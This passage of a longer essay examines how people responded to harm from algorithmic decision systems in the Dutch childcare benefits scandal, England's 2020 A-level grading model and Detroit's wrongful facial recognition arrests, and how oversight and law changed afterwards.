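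The benefits office tried to measure the model's effect in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, from just over 80,000 people. The compensation agency had recognised about 5,500 of these people as victims. By October 2024 it had recognised almost 38,000 victims in all, according to NL Times' *childcare benefits scandal*, so the model had selected roughly one recognised victim in seven. The true share may be higher, because the agency probably recognised many people in error. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims. If the model had selected none of those 20,000, it would have selected about three in ten of the remaining victims.

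The study also compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that officials had picked because the benefit was large. Excluding files chosen because the parent was a known victim, 146 of 500 people in the first group had been recognised as victims, and 145 of 500 in the second. Reviewers deliberately sampled different outcomes, so 29% is not the general rate. But the similar rates suggest that how a file was selected made little difference once officials had opened it.

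The office's investigation does not show that the model was fair, because it did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone. The office was also investigating itself, although two professors checked the method and results. If a model selects foreign parents for a harsh process more often than Dutch parents, it discriminates against them even if officials treat everyone in the process equally badly. An earlier analysis found that a second risk factor, related to citizens' service numbers, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, poor or not Dutch.

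The model's apparent success rate is also misleading. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the applications it selected. The sample contained 100 childcare files in which officials had stopped the benefit after the model selected the application. They had written to 92 of these parents for evidence, and 88 had not replied in full. Only six of the 88 received a reminder, although the law required one before payment stopped. A model trained on decisions like these may learn to select both people who claim too much and people who do not answer letters.

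Most of the harm therefore came from the law and the way officials and judges applied it, while the model helped determine who was exposed to that harm. Amnesty, which wrote its report about the model, calls it a small but important part of the scandal. Parents were dealing with a tax office and had never heard of the model, so their reactions are only indirect evidence of how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes. They are better evidence of how people respond to a large office that makes mistakes and will not explain them, and many people encounter algorithms through such offices.

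### What parents understood

In 2010 Gerda Deceuninck declared 30 minutes of extra childcare to make up for an earlier week in which she had declared too little. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), the tax office ruled that this was fraud, stopped all her benefits and demanded €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000. A court later placed her two daughters in care.

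A Robodebt recipient who found the right payslips could show that the government's figure was wrong, but Deceuninck could not deny the 30 minutes. Many other Dutch parents had also made a real but trivial mistake that officials then called fraud, so it would not be surprising if they blamed themselves. The Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* quotes the lawyer Ellen Pasman, who compares their experience to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the accused is guilty from the start. Like Ben, parents who thought the debt was their own fault were unaware of the authority's error, not fatalistic about it.

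Parents who suspected a mistake had trouble identifying it. Amnesty found that those who asked which document was missing or wrong often received no answer. The inquiry committee concluded that officials handled objections far too slowly and not independently of the person who had made the original decision. It wrote that for years "parents never had a chance".

Officials suspected parents in groups but sent each parent a separate demand, which made the pattern hard for parents to see. Childcare businesses could see it more easily because they had many customers in the same position. Nextens reports that a nursery in Almere complained after the authority stopped benefits for half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that officials were recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. When the government first considered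 redress for the CAF 11 parents in 2017, it still expected each of them to apply for damages separately.

Few parents objected formally. The 93,000 applications that the model selected led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals to a court. If only people who lost money objected, and each did so once, about 6% of those who lost money objected. Many of the others may have accepted a correct reduction rather than given up. Objecting was less hopeless than it may have seemed. In the sample of childcare files selected by the model, 67 contained an objection or a request for review, and officials granted 46 of these (69%). People with strong cases were probably more likely to object, so the others might not have done as well.

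Parents who took the all-or-nothing rule to court had much worse prospects. The Council of State held that the law left no room to reduce a repayment, even for a woman who pleaded serious financial hardship in 2013. Some parents may therefore have made a costly mistake by doubting that an objection would succeed, though doubts about the courts were accurate until October 2019.

### How the practice ended

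In the Netherlands, lawsuits had strengthened the harsh rule, whereas the Robodebt scheme ended after two people sued. The breakthrough came from a few persistent people inside and outside the government. One was the lawyer Eva González Pérez, who used internal documents to expose the affair. The journalist Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* later said that "it all started with Eva".

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families after officials had stopped their benefits, and recommended compensation. The benefits office already had a memo from that March in which its own technical coordinator admitted errors and also recommended compensation. Its managers did not follow the advice. A month after the Ombudsman's report, the state secretary, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. Wiebes later said under oath that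 this answer was "idiotic".

Members of parliament Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt kept asking questions, and journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. In June 2019, after the journalists had questioned the ministry, Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, accepted that the authority had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters. Snel still let officials collect debts by force in other cases until November, when parliament insisted that they stop. By Christmas, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation.

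For a decade, officials believed that only a new law could soften the rule. Some were uneasy about its effects, but neither ministry put a concrete amendment to its ministers. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reinterpreted the existing law to let officials award benefits in proportion to the costs a parent had paid. Fatalism among officials, who could have proposed a change at any time, probably did more damage here than fatalism among parents.

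### The resignation and the election

The inquiry committee published its findings on 17 December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In the election on 17 March, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's liberal-conservative party came first again with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than in 2017. The four governing parties together rose from 76 seats to 78. These results alone are not enough to conclude that voters did not care, or that they had come to expect such failures from government.

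That conclusion is doubtful because public and parliamentary pressure had already forced the cabinet to resign. The cabinet lost little by resigning, though, since the election was due in March anyway and ministers stayed on as caretakers. The government had also promised compensation, so some voters may have thought the cabinet had taken responsibility and the matter was being settled.

The pandemic probably explains the election result better than indifference does. Support for Rutte's party jumped in the polls during the first lockdown in spring 2020, months after the scandal became a major political issue. By the time of the election, the country was under a night curfew, and many voters were choosing who should manage the emergency.

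Voters who did want to punish someone had no obvious target. The state secretaries responsible for the tax authority had come from Rutte's party and the centrist D66, and the finance minister was a Christian Democrat. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been responsible for childcare policy, led the opposition Labour party until the day before the cabinet resigned. In the debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), one speaker objected when the opposition politician Geert Wilders blamed one man. An interviewee in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) complained that parliament had itself wanted more fraud cases caught and was now trying to shift the blame.

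The parties' gains and losses did not match their roles in the scandal. D66 gained five seats, although Snel belonged to it. Leijten's Socialist Party lost five of its 14 seats, although she had done much of the work of exposing the affair. This suggests low salience, meaning that the scandal counted for little when people chose a party, whatever they thought of it.

The people directly harmed could not have changed the result much on their own. A seat took about 69,500 votes, so even if all 38,000 people later recognised as victims had voted for the same party, each with a partner, they would have decided about one seat. Parents without Dutch citizenship, whom officials had been more likely to investigate, could not vote in the election.

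There is some evidence that voters rewarded those who exposed the scandal. Omtzigt, second on the Christian Democrats' list, received about 342,000 personal votes, enough for nearly five seats. But Omtzigt was also popular for other reasons, and the party still lost four seats. Omtzigt's new party, founded to campaign for better government, won 20 seats in 2023. Omtzigt left politics in April 2025, and the party lost all its seats that autumn.

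Trust in politicians fell during 2021, but those months also brought a long lockdown and the slowest cabinet formation in Dutch history. Measuring the scandal's effect would require following the same voters from before it became prominent and asking how much it affected their choice. Seat totals are weak evidence that voters were indifferent and weaker evidence that they were fatalistic, since a person could think the harm terrible and avoidable and still vote based on the pandemic.

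### Oversight of algorithms since 2020

The benefits office stopped using the model for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law. Its managers did not approve the assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021. The AP fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. These fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they probably mattered mainly for the publicity.

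In December 2022 the government opened a public register, which Amnesty had called for, where authorities describe the algorithms they use. The law did not require them to list any. The register makes it easier for journalists, researchers and members of parliament to find questionable systems, but it helps parents less because it does not show whether a model selected their application. In January 2023 the AP began coordinating the supervision of algorithms across sectors.

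Parliament has also kept asking for checks. When the tax authority reviewed its use of nationality in selecting people, members had the review extended to postcodes, surnames and internet addresses, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. The government's auditors examined the method, and the AP followed the work at its own request.

In 2024 the benefits office still wanted to use risk models, arguing that staff cannot check every application by hand. It was testing a new model for housing benefit. Staff were to assess the model's effects on human rights before using it routinely, and a person must still review every application it selects. If this works as described, the human rights assessment will be a safeguard that the old model lacked. But a person also made every decision under the old model, so human review alone will not protect anyone if the rules are harsh.

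### Compensation in 2026

The government set up a scheme to quickly pay parents a flat €30,000, or more if their losses were greater, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021). Many recipients had not been victims. Officials had warned of this for years, but senior officials and politicians ignored them, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry will not reclaim the money.

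A low bar for compensation, like a low cut-off in a fraud model, catches more genuine cases but also more false ones. An undeserved payment does far less harm to the person who gets it than a false accusation of fraud does, but the extra cases delayed help for the parents who had suffered most.

The agency had completed nearly all of its full assessments by early 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The remaining work is mostly on claims for additional damages. Parents can submit these through a government website and may get an offer within a month, or they can tell their story to an independent foundation, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation completes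 about 300 cases a month and would need to complete 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The ministry had hoped more people would use its faster website. Parents who choose the foundation may distrust the state, or they may want someone to listen.

In October 2026 the cabinet proposed a law to clarify the steps, deadlines and support that parents can expect, as Enneking (2026) describes in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*. Families who lost custody of their children have had less success. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, DutchNews reports, though the figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help and 30 had gained more visiting rights. The government had promised to review the files of all the removals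 but will not do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). Deceuninck's daughters are home again, and parents and children are still pressing the state secretary to carry out the review.

On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state is liable for the harm suffered by one affected parent's children, who had brought the case themselves. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling the following week (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

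## England's exam grades in August 2020

On 13 August 2020, English pupils received their A-level grades, which decide university places at 18. The exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so a statistical model had set most of the grades. Four days later, the exam regulator, Ofqual, abandoned the model and let pupils have the grades their teachers had proposed. Australian and Dutch families, by contrast, spent years getting their governments to admit a mistake. The pupils had several advantages that these families lacked, but they had them all at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

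### How the model turned rankings into grades

The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. For each subject, schools sent in the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of their pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that 37.7% of the teachers' A-level grades were A or A* (the top grade), compared with 25.2% of actual grades in 2019. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others. Roger Taylor later argued in *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual* that relying on teachers alone might have made social inequality worse.

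In all but the smaller classes, the model used the teachers' rankings and ignored their grades. It started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them for how well this year's class had done in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. For each grade, the share of the class that would get that grade or better was

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's earlier pupils who reached the grade, and *q* is the share of this year's class that would reach it if its pupils did as well as pupils nationally with similar GCSE results. *p* is the same figure as *q* for the earlier classes. The weight *r* is 1 if GCSE records exist for everyone and falls towards 0 as more are missing. The model then assigned the grades in order of rank.

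Suppose Farah is the strongest pupil in a class of 20, and her teachers expect an A*. Of the 60 pupils who took the subject at her school in the previous three years, none got an A* and three (5%) got an A. Farah's GCSE results put her in the top tenth nationally, and in Ofqual's illustrative table 36.1% of that group get an A*. Her class is like earlier ones except that she replaces a pupil from the bottom tenth, where 0.1% get an A*. With complete records, the share of the class due an A* is 0 + (36.1% − 0.1%) ÷ 20 = 1.8%. That is about a third of one pupil, which rounds to zero.

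Farah therefore gets an A. The same calculation raises the share of pupils due an A or better from 5% to 8.9%, or from one pupil to two after rounding, so the classmate ranked below her also gets an A because of Farah's excellent GCSEs. Farah could still have got an A* in the final step, when exam boards put all the country's pupils on a single scale and moved the grade boundaries to fit a national prediction. She would have been just below the A* boundary.

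The model could be just as rigid at the bottom of a class. In Ofqual's example, 4 of a school's 89 earlier pupils had failed. The 2020 class of 35 had better GCSE results than its predecessors, but the model still gave the pupil ranked last a failing grade, at least before the national adjustment.

Ofqual's model did not set grades for small classes. Ofqual measured class size by combining the number of pupils in 2020 with the number in earlier years, using an average that stays low if either number is low: 2 ÷ (1/*now* + 1/*past*). If the result was below 5, pupils got the grades their teachers had given them. Above 15, the model set the grades. Between 5 and 15, both counted, with the model given more weight as the result rose.

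| Pupils this year | Pupils in previous three years | Combined size | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0% |

If a school had three Latin pupils and their teacher proposed an A* for each, all three kept the grade, even if none of the school's previous nine Latin pupils had got one. Ofqual had a sound reason for exempting such small groups from its model, since no model can reliably predict results for so few people. But the exemption also left teachers' optimistic grades in place. It covered 72% of the schools and colleges offering Latin and 9% of those offering mathematics. The share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above it in mathematics.

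### Who lost by it

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. It lowered about 25,000 by two grades or more. Overall results were still better than the year before, with 27.6% of grades at A or A*. Pupils who objected were comparing the model's grades with those their teachers expected, not with the previous year's results.

Carr (2020) reported in *A-level results 2020*, on results day, that the share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Colleges feared they had lost out because their classes are large. The share of grades at C or above, though, rose slightly more at comprehensives than at private schools.

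Ofqual found no evidence that the process had disadvantaged any social or ethnic group. The model could still have been wrong about Farah, because a grade lost at one school and a grade gained at another cancel out in a group average. In tests on 2019 results, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects, leaving out the smallest classes. The tests assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, which nobody could check. A pupil can also lose a university place over one grade. UCAS, the university admissions service, said that 15,000 pupils had been turned down by their first choice on the model's grades.

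### Four days in August

Scotland had used a similar approach and already abandoned it after protests. On 12 August, the day before the English results, Williamson promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) defended the model as the fairest way to let pupils move on. On 15 August Ofqual published eight conditions for such appeals and suspended them within hours.

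By then pupils were demonstrating, and the magazine Dazed reported that thousands protested online and in the streets with the slogan "Fuck the algorithm". On 17 August Taylor announced the change in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, saying that Ofqual wanted to remove stress for young people and free head teachers to reopen schools. Whieldon reported in *Results fiasco* that pupils could keep their calculated grade if it was higher than their teacher's. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August.

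Politicians tried to shift the blame. The Conversation's *Gavin Williamson, Ofqual and the great A-level blame game* describes how Williamson insisted that Ofqual had repeatedly assured him the model was robust and fair, and argues that the public outcry defeated this strategy. Nerlich (2020) recounts that Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils on 26 August that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, a fortnight after he had called the system robust. The Institute for Government, in *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*, called blaming the algorithm "too easy and completely wrong".

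The public had not settled on a single culprit. Heaton et al. (2023) analysed the language of Twitter posts about the grades and found that posts variously held the algorithm, the government and Ofqual responsible and placed little blame on students. They add that the varied phrasing obscured who was at fault. Ministers reversed course despite this confusion.

The protesters won higher grades, but not necessarily accurate ones. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or A*, a share Ofqual had thought implausible. Experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that some pupils may have preferred a teacher's judgement for its own sake, but pupils also had an obvious interest in the more generous grade. The reversal lowered nobody's grade, but it suddenly left universities with too many qualified applicants.

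Some people had objected to the model because it favoured private schools, but those schools still had an advantage after the reversal. The Department for Education's *16 to 19 performance* gives the final rise in the share of A* grades as about 11 percentage points at independent schools, 6 at state-funded schools and 4 at colleges.

### Which advantages mattered

The best-supported explanation for the government's reversal is the number of people affected at once. In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson (2020) apologised for the distress and said the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. In Australia, Centrelink could cancel troublesome debts one at a time and carry on, but Ofqual faced hundreds of thousands of lowered grades in the same week, when universities were already filling their places. Williamson had a motive to describe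 a political defeat as an administrative problem, but the failed attempt to write rules for appeals supports his account.

The reversal was clearly faster because Ofqual could replace the model's grades with those schools had submitted in June, without assessing anyone again. The existence of a rival grade probably contributed to the protest too, since pupils had seen the predictions their schools made for university applications, although these were separate from the grades sent to Ofqual. Journalists could also read in Ofqual's report on results day how many grades the model had lowered. The British welfare ministry has never published a comparable figure for its fraud model.

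Pupils did not have to prove that their grades were wrong. They could not have done so because, as Ofqual pointed out, nobody will ever know what they would have got in exams they did not sit. In Australia, people whose payslips proved an error could still wait a year for a correction. In England's case, at least, having a credible alternative and many people in the same position did more to bring about a change than proof did in Australia.

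Being able to compare results with classmates plausibly contributed to the protests, but nobody has tested this. Meadway (2020), in *‘Fuck the Algorithm’*, argued that exam grades were unusually likely to provoke protest because a single, public process gave everyone an individual result that was supposed to reflect merit. Advertising algorithms also treat people individually, but people don't usually compare their advertisements with a friend's. Meadway expected most algorithms to cause no protest, partly because people would not notice them. The argument fits the Dutch case, where parents received separate demands and did not know about the model. But Meadway was a sympathetic columnist writing on the day of the reversal, and a single case cannot show which of the listed conditions mattered.

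Nobody accused the pupils of cheating, and the Twitter study suggests that the public did not blame them. This absence of stigma, unlike in the Australian case, probably had some effect, but no study has measured it. Pupils also had the advantage of protesting before a long dispute could exhaust them, as it did many Australians.

The pupils had support from adults. Carr reported that almost half of sixth-form college principals thought their pupils' grades were much lower than those they had submitted, and that four in five private school heads called the grades unfair. Ministers and newspapers tend to listen to such people. Their complaints appeared on results day, along with the pupils', so it is unclear from the record whether the pupils would have won without them.

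Scotland's reversal may have helped the protesting pupils in England by showing that a government would give way. In Witte's terms, that would have raised their sense of efficacy, but no one surveyed the protesters about what they expected. Comparing the four UK nations does not show whether efficacy mattered either, because all four used statistical models and then withdrew them, and pupils in each had much the same advantages.

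Pupils aged 16 benefited from the change without having to protest. They were due to receive their GCSE results on 20 August, and the model would have decided nearly all of them, but older pupils had won the change before then. Ofqual's *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020) confirms that the younger pupils also received the higher of the two grades.

### Reviews and the law since 2020

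On 14 August, before the reversal, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, to review the models. The society had earlier offered to help Ofqual build its model, but withdrew because it would not accept the secrecy agreement Ofqual required. The Office for Statistics Regulation published *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* in March 2021, drawing lessons from all four UK nations.

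The Office for Statistics Regulation worried mainly about the opposite of public fatalism. Its *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* warned that public bodies had become less willing to use models for fear of a backlash. In *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), the regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, complained that debate swings between blind optimism and complete rejection. If officials did become more cautious, the protest over grades put pressure on departments that had nothing to do with exams. But the welfare ministry began using its model for benefit advances that same year, so the effect did not reach every department.

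Kolkman (2020), in *F\*\*k the algorithm?*, argued that a "critical audience" of people ready to challenge a system protects against bias better than making algorithms explainable does. Benjamin (2022), in *#FuckTheAlgorithm*, studied the slogan's use on social media as part of everyday resistance. However, a slogan can stay in use after a dispute ends without becoming a demand for legislation, and British law has since become more permissive.

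In 2020, Article 22 of the UK's data protection law largely prohibited significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement (Freshfields, *UK data reforms unpacked*). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. According to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the restriction now applies only to decisions that use special category data, meaning sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about other significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the reforms the biggest departure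 from European data protection law since Brexit.

The Act shows that the protest did not produce a lasting majority in Parliament for tighter rules, but the public may still have wanted them. People may favour strict rules when asked and still not notice a change to data protection law, which, unlike the exam grades, does not immediately affect anyone's university place.

Neither version of the law clearly covers a system like Ofqual's. Ofqual maintained that every grade rested on teachers' judgements, alone or combined with statistics, so it could have argued that people were meaningfully involved. The welfare ministry can make the same argument, because an employee decides every request that its model flags. What a court or regulator counts as meaningful involvement may matter more to claimants than the law's change from prohibition to permission.

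On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) notes that "automated decision-making" still refers to decisions made entirely by automated means. Under the timetable in ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), organisations have needed a procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026. This new duty makes objecting easier, but people must still suspect that something went wrong before they use the procedure.

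## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in Detroit

Detroit police arrested three people between 2019 and 2023 for crimes they had not committed, after facial recognition software suggested them as suspects. All three later sued. Unlike the English pupils, who received their grades on the same morning and could compare them, each suspect was alone in custody with no obvious reason to think a computer was involved. Detroit has since adopted some of the strictest rules in the United States on police use of facial recognition. A few people brought about these rules, and they could do so only because they found out what had gone wrong.

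### How a search produces a suspect

A search begins with a probe photo, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with every photo in a database and ranks the photos by similarity. Police can set a threshold, the minimum score a photo needs to appear in the results. They can also ask for a fixed number of candidates, which the software returns even if the person they want is not in the database. An examiner then compares the candidates with the probe photo by eye and may choose one as a lead. According to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), a presentation to the city's police oversight board, the FBI trains the department's examiners, and investigators must not treat a lead as a positive identification.

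Large databases make convincing mistakes likely. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger for another in one comparison in a million. If police search 10,000 photos that do not include the culprit, the chance of at least one false match is about 1%. If they search 10 million, they should expect about ten false matches. With *N* photos and a false match rate of *f* per comparison, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. Each of those ten people would look very like the person in the probe photo, because the software selects for resemblance. Police still want large databases because the culprit is more likely to be in one.

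Human review of facial recognition matches is less reliable than it sounds. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, cited research on this in a court brief (ACLU (2024)). In one of the studies, by David White and colleagues in 2015, people given lists of candidates from such software chose wrongly more than half the time when the faces were of adults. Passport officers did no better than students, although specially trained examiners did considerably better than both.

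A photo lineup may not catch a false facial recognition match either. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024), the ACLU argues that a lineup is biased when software has chosen the suspect, because the other people in it will look less like the culprit. A witness who picks the wrongly matched suspect then seems to confirm the match, but has been misled by the same resemblance as the software.

### What official tests show

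The best software is now very accurate on good photos. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the leading algorithms fail to find the right person in roughly one search in a thousand, even among 12 million people. Most of the algorithms it has tested have shown demographic bias, but the differences between groups are now very small for the top-ranked ones, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Police do not necessarily use those algorithms, and security cameras rarely take good photos.

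British police were using much worse facial recognition software in 2025. That December the Home office, the interior ministry, released the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that police used to search their national database. At one setting tested, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office had already bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in testing.

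*The Guardian* reported that month that police chiefs had raised the match threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then lowered it again after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Police leaders chose to accept more false matches in return for more leads, and the people who might be falsely matched had no part in the decision and did not know about it.

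Even if facial recognition were equally accurate for every race, its errors would not fall equally on Detroit's residents. About 78% of residents are Black, but 97 of the 102 people whose photos police ran through the system in 2023 were Black, as were 25 of 27 in 2024. Detroit's own searches use a database that includes mugshots, so people with past arrests are more likely to come up as false matches.

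### Three arrests

In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how police had run a facial recognition search on a blurry still of a shoplifter from a watch shop's security video, and got a possible match with Williams's expired driving licence. They then showed his photo in a lineup to a security contractor who had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video.

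Williams knew he was innocent but did not know why police suspected him. As *The New York Times* reported that June, he held the still next to his face during questioning, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Without that remark, Williams might have thought a witness had mistaken him for someone else. At first he wanted an apology and a policy change, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In April 2021, with the ACLU and students and staff from a University of Michigan law clinic, he sued the city, its police chief and the detective.

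Police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019, before they arrested Williams, but Oliver's case became public only after Williams's. The probe photo showed a dark-skinned man in a red hooded top, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos and the suspect's were not. Oliver sued in September 2020. Court records name Detective Donald Bussa as a defendant in both men's lawsuits.

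Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February 2023 over a carjacking. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) recounts the investigation. Police had a low-quality image of a woman who had spent time with the victim before a man stole his car at gunpoint. Her hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. Facial recognition software returned 73 candidates, and an examiner chose Woodruff from among them. Two colleagues approved the choice, but nobody recorded how the examiner had made it. The victim then picked Woodruff's photo, an eight-year-old mugshot, from a lineup.

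Police had a better lead from a man they had arrested driving the stolen car the day before the lineup. He told them the woman's name was Trinidad and that he was friends with her on Facebook. Police could have avoided the error by following up on what he said, whatever the software's faults.

The detective in charge realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, because Woodruff was pregnant and the woman in the video was not. She told her superior, who said to question Woodruff anyway. In the court's account, the detective asked Woodruff about her whereabouts, the victim and the petrol station, and did not mention the facial recognition software. The detective also told the magistrate, who said that only a prosecutor or a judge could drop the case. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 7 March, 19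 days after the arrest.

None of the three accepted the error as something that just happens with computers, but they had advantages that other suspects may lack. Williams heard the detective's remark, Oliver could point to his tattoos, and Woodruff was visibly pregnant.

### The chief's 96%

The technology site Motherboard reported that James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated at a public meeting in June 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it by itself. The meeting took place days after Williams's story appeared.

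Craig had not tested the software, and any long list of candidates would produce a similar figure. If each of the 73 candidates in Woodruff's case was a different person, at most one could be the woman in the video, so choosing at random would be wrong at least 98.6% of the time. Craig's point was that the department never used the software alone. By that reasoning, the department could keep the technology even if errors were certain, because a person would catch them. A divided City Council voted that September to renew the contract. Woodruff's arrest less than three years later showed that the human check could fail even with three people involved.

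Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure and continued to call for a ban. Their campaign had begun before anyone knew of a wrongful arrest. According to Metro Times, Detroiters urged the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, to ban the technology less than a year before police arrested Williams, but the commissioners and the mayor continued to support it. People on both sides believed that error was inevitable, but officials saw this as a reason for safeguards rather than a ban.

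### The board, the lawsuits and the settlement

Police had bought the software in 2017 and used it for almost two years without a policy specific to it. After intense public criticism, the board approved one in 2019. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, banned live surveillance, and required supervisor approval of each match and weekly reports to the board. It also prohibited arrests based on a match alone. In Woodruff's case, the victim had also picked her photo, so police could view the arrest as based on more than a match.

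Woodruff sued in August 2023. Within days the new police chief, James White, acknowledged that including a lookalike in a lineup can taint it, and announced tighter rules. Her case seems to have helped change the policy, although she lost it two years later. A warrant normally protects a detective from a claim of false arrest unless the detective lied or recklessly left out something important, and Judge Judith Levy found no evidence of that. Levy did not rule on whether the software had tainted the evidence, because Woodruff's side had expressly declined to argue that it had, but she indicated that the ACLU's arguments on the question were compelling. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer said the city had offered to settle and an appeal was planned.

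Williams settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules, which the board had approved that May. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the agreement. Police cannot arrest anyone based only on a match and a lineup, and they need independent evidence before holding a lineup. The officer who runs the lineup must not know who the suspect is. Reports must disclose poor image quality and any editing of the photo, and prosecutors must receive these reports whenever they file charges. Breaking the rules can lead to dismissal. The city cannot weaken these protections for four years, and a federal court can enforce them.

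| | Searches | Produced a lead | Photos of Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% | 111 |
| 2023 | 102 | 39% | 97 |
| 2024 | 27 | 56% | 25 |
| 2025 | 9 | 11% | 9 |

The fall in facial recognition searches is the clearest sign that the pressure worked. The department attributes it to the stricter rules that took effect in August 2024, though the changes announced the year before may also have contributed. BridgeDetroit reports 28 searches for 2024, a slightly higher figure. Detroit police can still ask the state police to run searches, but the department says its reports to the board include these.

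The department has no data on how many arrests or convictions resulted from the technology, so these figures don't show how many crimes go unsolved because police search less. The missing data also makes it hard for residents to decide whether the benefit is worth some errors. Victoria Camille, a member of the board, welcomed the decline and told BridgeDetroit that police should use the technology only as a last resort.

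The settlement also required police to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition match between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. This could help people who never learned that software was involved. The department said in 2026 that the audit was complete, but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of its findings.

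### Arrests elsewhere, and those nobody knows about

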